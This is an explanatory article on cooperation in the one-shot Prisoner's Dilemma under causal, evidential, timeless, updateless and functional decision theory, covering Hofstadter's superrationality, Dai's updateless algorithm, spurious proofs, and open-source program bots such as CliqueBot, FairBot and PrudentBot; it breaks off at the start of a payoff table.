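# Cooperating with a player who runs a similar decision procedure, in updateless and timeless decision theory

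## The dilemma, the two decision theories and the claim

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In standard game theory, two rational players who meet only once will both defect. Some decision theorists argue that if both players reason in the same way, or similarly enough, their choices will match, and a player who knows this has grounds to cooperate. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and timeless decision theory (TDT), two theories of rational choice from around 2009, turn that argument into a general rule for making decisions.

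### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, tested the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each can either confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for minor charges.

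In numbers, with the player's own payoff first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defection gives the higher payoff in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. A player needs to know only their own payoffs to see this. The other player can reason in the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Neither can do better alone, because a player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0.

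The dominance argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Anatol Rapoport's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses 10, 1, −1 and −10 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and defection dominates there too. The sizes of the payoffs matter when a player is fairly sure, but not certain, that the other will make the same choice.

The payoffs already cover everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. Newcomers often appeal to sympathy or fairness to escape the dilemma, but this changes the game. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the point by replacing the two prisoners with humanity and a machine that values only paperclips. They compete for a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. Hardly anyone wants to be fair to the machine, yet both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An argument for cooperating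 has to work for a player who, all things considered, prefers the payoff of 5 to the payoff of 3.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Let *x* be the probability the player assigns to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3*x*, and defecting is worth 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Since the player's act has no influence on the other player, *x* is the same in both sums, and defecting is worth 1 + *x* more, whatever the value of *x*. A CDT player therefore defects even against an exact copy of themselves.

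Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a player chooses the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. The player uses two probabilities instead of one, because their own act may be evidence about the other player's. Let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates given that the player does, and *q* the probability that the other cooperates given that the player defects. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*. Against an exact copy, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so an EDT player cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

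In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate the contrast with two psychological twins. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Whatever one twin does, the other gets $1,000 more by defecting, so two CDT players both defect and get $1,000 each.

The two theories recommend different choices only if the players are enough alike. If the other player matches the player's choice with probability *m*, whichever choice it is, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*m* and defecting 5 − 4*m*. An EDT player therefore cooperates only if *m* is above 5/7, about 71%. With other payoffs the threshold can be far lower. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), uses payoffs much like those of the twins, and there a match probability just above 50.05% is enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) says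 that an EDT player will cooperate given even a small shift in the probability that the other does. That is true for payoffs like Lewis's but not for 5, 3, 1 and 0, where *p* must exceed *q* by more than a third.

Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers were already debating. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000. Lewis replaced the predictor with a second prisoner. Each prisoner is offered $1,000 and gets $1 million if the other turns down the $1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, which is more reliable the more alike they are. José Luis Bermúdez has objected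 that a player in the Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's problem requires a probabilistic link between act and prediction.

Lewis thought that defecting is rational however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. In his view, whether each gets the million does not depend on whether they take the thousand. Leslie (1991), another philosopher, replied that Lewis had not accepted the conclusion his own points supported. In Leslie's example, a person has an exact double in the other half of a symmetrical universe. If the person wants a bird killed over there, they need only throw a stone here, since the double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie coined the word "quasi-causing" for this and held that it guarantees results as well as real causation does. Lewis and Leslie agree about what two doubles will do, but disagree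 about whether a person deciding may treat the double's act as something that varies with their own.

### Superrationality

Philosophers were discussing the argument for cooperation by the 1970s. Robert Nozick described a Dilemma between twins in 1969, and Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that two prisoners who are alike in being rational have reason to cooperate. Lewis observed that two prisoners might also be alike in being prone to the same kinds of irrationality. The name "superrationality" comes from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his *Scientific American* columns.

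In his June 1983 column, Hofstadter described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each was to answer with a single C or D, which would count as their move against all nineteen others. Each pairing would pay a player $5, $3, $1 or nothing, so each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter assumed that reason alone determines an answer. If so, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The friends all face the same situation, so either every rational player chooses C or every rational player chooses D, and they need only work out which outcome has the higher payoff. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He also checked whether they might do better by randomising. If both players in a two-person game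 cooperate with the same probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises steadily from 1 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so certain cooperation is best.

To many people this sounds like magic. One of the friends, Sidney Nagel, defected with regret because he thought nothing he did would affect anybody else. Hofstadter answered with the schoolchildren again. A child who notices a mistake and changes 49 to 39 revises a belief about what was on the other child's paper all along, and doesn't suppose that the figure there has just changed too.

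That answers the charge of magic, but it doesn't refute CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept that rational players in the same position all choose alike, and add that they all defect. To justify cooperating, a player has to treat their own choice as settling what the others choose, and Hofstadter had no general rule for when that is legitimate.

Hofstadter had hoped his friends would cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15, so anyone who had followed Hofstadter's logic would have received $15. He complained that the cooperators he heard from had the wrong reasons. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another had flipped a coin. A poll of twenty acquaintances cannot refute an argument about ideal reasoners. But the argument requires the players to reason alike, and these bright people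 did not, even though they had all received the same letter.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

EDT already supports cooperation with a copy, so the motive for a new theory must come from elsewhere. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) points to cases where EDT seems to go wrong. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects them slightly. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Everyone is better off chewing. But chewing suggests that one has the gene, so a straightforward EDT player gives up gum. Some defenders of EDT deny that it leads to this choice, but by their own account, their argument also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

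Yudkowsky wanted a rule that would have a player both chew the gum and cooperate with the copy. The correlation in the gum case comes from a gene, which does not run anyone's reasoning, whereas the copy runs the same calculation as the player and its choice is the answer. This is a logical dependence, meaning that fixing the output of one computation settles the output of another, or at least makes a particular output more likely, with no causal contact between them. The standard illustration is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048.

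Under timeless decision theory (TDT), a player chooses as if setting the output of their decision algorithm wherever that algorithm, or one like it, runs. The decision algorithm is the abstract computation that turns a player's information into a choice, not the brain or machine that carries it out. Yudkowsky presented the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, one that permits mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances".

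Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Dai models the world as a program, or one of several possible programs, that calls the player's algorithm. Under UDT, the player chooses the output that is best by its prior preferences over the programs that contain its algorithm. The theory is called updateless because the player does not revise those preferences after making observations. If another player's code is logically equivalent to the player's own, choosing an output also determines what that code returns.

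Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later formulation common to updateless and timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, who list Dai's post and the TDT paper among its predecessors, reduced it to the question "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" A CDT player asks which physical act causes the best outcome. An FDT player facing a twin notices that the twin is following the same reasoning, compares the outcome if both cooperate with the outcome if both defect, and cooperates.

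None of this proves that Lewis was mistaken. Yudkowsky concedes that observation can't settle the choice between CDT, EDT and TDT, because they differ only about what would have followed from decisions that nobody made. His case against CDT is that its followers evaluate a world they could know to be impossible, in which the same computation gives two different answers. A causal theorist can reply that if two copies are both about to cooperate and some outside force makes one of them defect, that one collects 5 instead of 3. The two camps disagree about whether this is the right way to imagine making a different decision.

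### What the claim amounts to

On LessWrong a commenter compressed the case for cooperation into two statements. A UDT player who can predict the other's decision algorithm, for instance by reading its code, will "precommit to the dominant joint strategy", provided that the other is going to answer in kind. A TDT player goes further and cooperates even with an opaque player, one whose code nobody can read, on the presumption that this player too is applying an analogous algorithm to the same information. (The exchange was about Chicken, a related game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, but the reasoning carries over.)

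To precommit usually means to bind oneself in advance, for example by signing a contract or making a resolution that one cannot later revoke. Here nobody promises or signs anything, and the players need not have communicated. A player's algorithm outputs "cooperate", and the other player either reads that algorithm or runs one like it. The commitment holds, to the extent that it does, because an algorithm gives the same output each time it runs on the same input.

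"Dominant" is further from its usual sense. In game theory a dominant move is best whatever the other player does, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that move is defection, including for UDT and TDT players. The commenter was comparing only mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, with mutual defection, which gives each player 1. "Best joint strategy" is a safer name for the pair of choices that gives both players the most among the pairs their similarity leaves possible. Without the similarity, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 are also possible, and the ordinary argument for defecting applies again.

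The claim is weaker for players who cannot see each other's code. Code is evidence of how its owner will choose, but without it the players must rely on a presumption that they are alike, which may be false. A comment under Dai's post raised this problem early on. In its example, two people each design an AI, and the AIs face some single-player Newcomb-like puzzles before playing one Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their code hidden. If the designers would themselves defect in a one-shot game, they have reason to build that in, even as an exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless algorithm. Each AI could then solve every puzzle correctly and still defect against the other.

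Anyone deciding whether to cooperate on these grounds, or judging someone who did, has to start with what each player can see of the other, which may be the whole code or only the fact that both face the same choice. They then have to ask whether the similarity comes from a shared computation or only from a shared background, as with the gum-chewers. The degree of similarity matters too, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a 70% chance of a match is still too low for an EDT player to cooperate. If the players' payoffs or algorithms differ, "both cooperate" may no longer be the obvious joint strategy, and they have to settle on one. The last question is who could exploit the policy by passing for a similar player and then defecting to get the 5.

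## Reading the other player's code: the updateless procedure

A player who can read the other's code can work out how the other's choice is related to their own, without having to guess whether the two of them are alike. UDT is a procedure for doing this. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described it for an AI whose decision algorithm, S, can read its own source code. S takes an input, X, containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns a decision, Y.

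### Dai's algorithm

The designer gives S a list of programs to care about. Each one is a complete description of a way the world might be, with S embedded somewhere in it. The designer also gives S a utility function, which assigns a value to every way those programs might run. On receiving X, S does the following:

1. It searches the programs for every place where they call S with input X. All of these calls will return whatever S now returns.
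2. It searches for other routines whose output depends logically on its own. One routine might always return the same output as S. Another might return only the first bit of that output, or agree with S on some inputs and not on others.
3. For each possible output Y, it works out how the programs would run if S returned Y.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The third step is the hard one because tracing everything that follows from a line of code can take more time than any computer has, so S will often be unsure how a program would run. Dai gave S a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible runs. McAllister (2011) wrote the rule out formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) be the probability that the programs run as described in *E* if S returns *Y* on input *X*, and let *U*(*E*) be the utility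 of that run. S then returns the *Y* that maximizes the sum of *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*) over all possible runs.

Neither Dai nor McAllister specified *M*. Dai listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and offered expected utility as a placeholder until somebody solved it. The rule therefore specifies how S should act on its beliefs about code, but not how S should form them.

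S is updateless, so it keeps its original weights on the programs after seeing X. It can ignore any program that never calls S with X and doesn't depend on S's output in any other way, because that program will run the same whatever S does. Dai illustrated the difference updatelessness makes with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks S for $100. On tails, it pays S $10,000 if it predicts that S would have paid on heads. S starts with $100, and the coin lands heads. A player who updates on this stops considering the tails world and keeps the $100. S still counts both worlds. Paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so S pays.

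### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a world program

A world program for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only a few lines. Here T is the other player's algorithm, and `payoff` looks up the first player's payoff in the table of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

```
def world():
    a = S("Prisoner's Dilemma")
    b = T("Prisoner's Dilemma")
    return payoff(a, b)
```

The other player reasons about a mirror image of this program, which returns the second player's payoff.

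Suppose that T is an exact copy of S. The program then calls S twice with the same input. If S returns "cooperate", both *a* and *b* are "cooperate" and the program returns 3. If S returns "defect", both are "defect" and the program returns 1. S therefore cooperates. It never considers the outcomes worth 5 and 0, because no output of S leads to them.

Now suppose T is different code that always gives the same answer as S, such as a translation into another programming language or a version that compares the payoffs in a different order. The program now calls S only once, so a search for calls to S would miss the connection. S has to work out from T's code that the two always agree. It then compares 3 with 1 again and cooperates.

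No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output, so S will miss some equivalences. When it does, it treats T's answer as fixed and defects. T, which always answers as S does, defects too, and both players get 1. S may also assign a high probability to T matching it without being certain. It then compares 3*p* with 1 + 4*q*, as an EDT player does, where *p* and *q* are again the chances that T cooperates if S does and if S defects. S gets *p* and *q* from reasoning about what T computes, whereas an EDT player may use any evidence, including how often similar players have matched in the past.

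Finally, suppose that T's code has nothing to do with S. T might always return "cooperate" or always return "defect", whatever S returns. The ordinary dominance argument then applies, so S defects. A UDT player, like a CDT player, therefore defects against a player who cooperates unconditionally.

### Replacing intuition with proof

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced the unspecified intuition with a procedure that a computer could in principle run. In the model, a program called world() calls another program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for machine-checkable proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns *a*, then world() returns *u*". It then returns the *a* from the proved statement with the highest *u*.

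If the agent plays against its own copy, it can find two short proofs, that world() returns 3 if agent() returns "cooperate" and that world() returns 1 if agent() returns "defect". Both follow from the code of world() alone, so the agent doesn't need to examine its own code to find them. Since 3 is the higher payoff, it cooperates. If the opponent is a different program, the agent also needs a proof that the two programs always return the same value.

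A commenter under Slepnev's post pointed out that the world program then need not contain the agent's code. It might instead contain two other programs that the agent can prove equivalent to itself. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) develops this idea. The world program takes no inputs, so its output is already determined, but the agent can still control it in the sense that the output follows from what the agent returns.

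This version has more trouble with an unrelated opponent than Dai's does. If the agent can prove that the opponent always cooperates, it proves that cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 5, so it defects. If it can prove nothing about the opponent, it has no proven payoffs to compare, and a later version includes the instruction to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair" in this situation. Dai's S could instead fall back on probabilities.

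The agent is deterministic and will return only one answer, so one of the two premises is false, and in logic a false premise implies everything. A sound proof system, meaning one that proves only truths, prevents the agent from exploiting this to prove that defecting would bring it a million. Suppose the agent could prove, well within the length limit, that it does not defect. A few more lines would prove "if I defect, I get a million". That would be the highest payoff on its list, so it would defect, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do. The statement the agent acts on is also true in the ordinary way, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

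### Valid proofs that mislead

That argument rules out absurdly high payoffs, but not absurdly low ones. Suppose the agent stops at the first proof it finds for each act, and the first one about cooperating proves "if I cooperate, I get 0". The agent compares 0 with the 1 it would get from defecting, and defects against its own copy. The proof is valid, and the statement it proves is true because the agent does not cooperate, which makes the premise false. Writers on UDT call this a spurious proof.

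*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent could find a proof that leads it to take the worse of two acts. One act pays 5, the other pays 10, and the agent knows the order in which it will find proofs. It can prove that if there is a proof that it takes the 5, it will find a proof that the other act pays 0, and so will take the 5. By Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, the agent can then prove that it takes the 5, and it does.

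Checking that the proofs are valid does not protect the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program supplies the agent with a proof, and the agent follows any proof that passes its checks. The supplier can find a valid proof in favour of the 5. This could also happen by accident. If someone adds a long calculation to the part of the world program that pays 10, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one can skip that part and stay short. An agent that looks first at the acts with short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

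Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. The agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to the statements that act 1 pays 1 and that act 2 pays 5, so the agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Both conditional statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take act 1. A designer who scored the intuition by how often it assigned high probability to false statements would find nothing wrong with it. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* also finds that uncertainty helps little.

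Slepnev's original method works if the length limit leaves room for the genuine proof and for combining it with a spurious one. An agent that found both "if I cooperate, I get 0" and "if I cooperate, I get 3" could combine them into a proof that it doesn't cooperate, and from there prove that cooperating gives it a payoff of a million. The argument about absurdly high payoffs then applies, so a sound system cannot produce the spurious proof. However, the agent cannot read off the right limit from the world program.

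Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these models with Slepnev, proposed a different safeguard. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some act, and if there is, it takes that act immediately. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls this "playing chicken with the universe". Any proof that the agent won't take an act would lead the agent to take it, so a sound system contains no such proofs. In the Dilemma against a copy, the system can prove that cooperating yields 3. If it could also prove that cooperating yields 0, the two results together would prove that the agent does not cooperate, and the agent would respond by cooperating. The spurious proof therefore cannot exist, and the agent cooperates on the basis of the true payoffs.

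This version relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) describes an agent that does not need one. The agent searches until it has proved what payoff each act would give, and notes the length *L* of the longest of these proofs. It then searches for a proof shorter than 10^*L* that it will not take some particular act. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act. Otherwise, it takes the act with the highest payoff. This works as long as spurious proofs are not exponentially shorter than genuine ones.

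Benson-Tilsen considered simple agents that have an oracle and look for proofs in a known order. The only orders that guarantee the best act start, for every act, with the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as playing chicken, so these agents have no alternative to it. Benson-Tilsen had some reservations about the result, because the agent deliberately damages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also does not extend cleanly to agents that use probabilities, which would have to work out what follows from acts to which they give probability 0. Others had hoped that genuine statements could be recognised by their shorter proofs, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this test fails.

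In the oracle version, two identical players with identical payoffs cooperate. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant called that case trivial. The participant said that the case of players with different algorithms seemed moderately difficult, and that researchers had "no foothold at all" on the case of players with different payoffs.

### The same algorithm with different inputs

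So far, both players have received the same input. In real life their inputs would differ, because they sit in different rooms, have different memories, and each may know whether they are player 1 or player 2. Even if both run S, S(1) and S(2) are different computations and may give different answers.

In February 2010 Dai found a problem of this kind that his algorithm could not solve. Someone has been copied, and the two copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

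Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, and copy 2 faces the same problem in reverse. If S predicts that the copies will give the same answer, both options are worth $0. If it assigns equal probability to the other copy's two possible answers, both are worth $5. The options tie in either case, so if S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies will return A and get nothing.

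Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy instead of a single output. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an output to every input. Here there are four:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Each copy draws up this table before taking its own number into account. Two policies are tied for best, and the alphabetical rule picks the one in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Both copies reach the same policy because they do the same calculation. Each copy then looks at its number and makes the choice the policy assigns to that number. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now assigns a probability *M*(*f*, *E*) to each run *E* given a policy *f*. The algorithm finds the best policy, *f*\*, and on receiving *X* returns *f*\*(*X*).

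*UDT1.01* (2024) recounts that Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best policy, since the original algorithm already took account of the logical correlations between its instances. The two copies are correlated, but neither can work out from this which of the two good policies to follow. A designer could fix the original algorithm by giving it an intuition that favours A on input 1 and B on input 2, but that intuition would already have to contain the answer.

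The same method applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between numbered players. Suppose S ranks the policies as if it were equally likely to be either player. If both cooperate, the average payoff is 3. If one cooperates and the other defects, it is 2.5, and if both defect, it is 1. The best policy is for both to cooperate, but this depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the best policy would be for one player to defect and the other to cooperate, with an average payoff of 3.5.

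Cooperation also depends on both players ranking the policies in the same way. If each cares only about their own payoff, player 1 will prefer the policy in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, and player 2 will prefer the reverse. Each then follows their preferred policy, so both defect. To cooperate, players with different inputs therefore need a common standpoint for comparing policies as well as a shared algorithm. UDT1.1 provides this standpoint by ranking policies before either player takes account of who they are.

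### When one player can predict the other

Being able to read the other player's code can leave an agent worse off. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out whether the closed box contains $1 million. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

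Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob can run Alice's code from start to finish, while Alice can only reason about Bob's code in outline. Once Bob has run her code, he knows what she will do, and defecting gives him a higher payoff either way. Alice can see that Bob will defect whatever she does, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1, even though each correctly worked out the consequences of their choices.

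Running the same algorithm may not help Alice and Bob. Bob's copy has Alice's answer and Alice's copy doesn't have Bob's, so they are no longer doing the same calculation. Even when neither has run the other's code, a careless implementation of UDT can fail to cooperate. Alice reasons that if she committed to cooperating, Bob would know and would defect. That outcome is impossible if their outputs must match, but Alice has treated Bob as her predictor and overlooked that he is also her copy.

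UDT1.1 as it stands doesn't solve this. It ignores the player's observations when choosing a policy, but what Bob learns by running Alice's code comes from his own thinking. He would have to settle on a policy before finishing the calculation. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to stop calculating early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but only after establishing that the predictor is reliable.

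Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code for at most *N* steps. If *N* is a huge number with a short definition, such as a power of ten, the agent can find a short proof that taking one box pays, and stop well before step *N*. If *N* is a huge random number, any proof about the world has to include all its digits, and an exhaustive search for a proof that long takes more than *N* steps. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) considers pairs in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so each can in some sense predict the other. In one case, a proof-searching UDT agent takes only the closed box, and in another it takes both.

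Bob's ability to predict Alice is harmful only because he defects whatever he predicts. If he cooperated exactly when he could prove that Alice would, as the program FairBot does, Alice would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she would cooperate.

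## Cooperating with code that differs from one's own

FairBot belongs to a branch of game theory in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Two programs can cooperate even if they are neither copies of each other nor logically equivalent, because each can check whether the other will cooperate with it.

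### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium in 2004. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state it as follows. Let Σ be the set of programs the players may submit, all of which halt whatever code they are given. Let run(π, ρ) be the move that program π returns after reading program ρ. If player 1 submits π and player 2 submits ρ, player 1's payoff is

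*U*₁(π, ρ) = *u*₁(run(π, ρ), run(ρ, π)),

where *u*₁ is player 1's payoff in the ordinary table of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player 2's payoff, *U*₂, works in the same way. A pair of programs (π\*, ρ\*) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting something else:

- *U*₁(π\*, ρ\*) ≥ *U*₁(π, ρ\*) for every π in Σ
- *U*₂(π\*, ρ\*) ≥ *U*₂(π\*, ρ) for every ρ in Σ

Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. But other equilibria now exist, because a player who switches programs may also change what the other player's program does.

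A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. If a designer swaps one program for another, the opponent reads the new code and may respond differently, which is ordinary causal influence. CDT and UDT disagree only about which move a player should choose once the code is fixed.

Howard and McAfee, and later Tennenholtz, described the same program for achieving cooperation. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. Two identical CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

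CliqueBot compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour, so if one designer adds a space or renames a variable, each CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Both players then get 1, although their programs follow the same rule. Barasz and colleagues write that a population of slightly different CliqueBots would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of approved programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones should be on it.

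A program can also run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that did this would run each other forever. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a remedy: each program acts without running the other some small fraction of the time. If it cooperates on those occasions, the chain of simulations eventually ends in a cooperative move, which every program along the chain copies. The drawback is that such a program occasionally cooperates with a defector.

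### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for a proof about the other program's behaviour:

```
def FairBot(other):
    if PA proves "other(FairBot) = cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Because code and proofs can be written as numbers, PA can prove statements about programs, including programs that search for proofs in PA. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, and cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

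The outcome is harder to predict when FairBot meets another FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code, since the programs might cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will, or defect because no such proof exists. Each program also seems to need the other to finish its proof search first.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. Write □φ for the statement "PA contains a proof of φ". One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", for every statement φ. According to Löb's theorem, it does so only when it can already prove φ:

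If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

To apply this, call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can then establish each of these lines:

1. □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does. For the same reason, □B → A.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
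3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone with a proof that both cooperate also has a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they search for, and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the proof-searching version of UDT, first proved this in an unpublished draft. The derivation does not assume that the two programs have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages, provided that PA can verify line 1 for both.

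The theorem itself rests on a sentence that refers to its own provability. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate", and suppose that PA proves □C → C. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → C. In words, Ψ means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians can build such sentences because sentences, too, can be written as numbers.
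2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA can also prove that Ψ has a proof, by checking it. Putting the two together gives a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
3. Since □C → C, it follows that □Ψ → C.
4. Line 3 is exactly what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by line 3, C follows.

The programs avoid an infinite regress because neither has to finish simulating the other before it acts. It is enough to prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate.

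The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied the reverse, a program called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because the same reasoning produces a proof of mutual defection, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

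A program that would defect after proving that the other player will cooperate cannot get 5 instead of 3 against FairBot. When two FairBots play each other, the proof exists only because FairBot cooperates when it finds one. If a designer rewrote one of them to defect at that point, line 1 of the derivation would be false, and the other FairBot would find no proof and would defect.

### PrudentBot

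FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. In their example, a person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour.

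PrudentBot, their improved program, cooperates only if it finds proofs of two things:

- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

The second proof requires a stronger system than PA. Suppose the other program is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that this proof doesn't exist. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that some statement has no proof in PA would prove that PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA cannot do this unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove that both FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot. The first test is then circular in the same way as with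 two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with its own copy.

With the row program's payoff first, the outcomes are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
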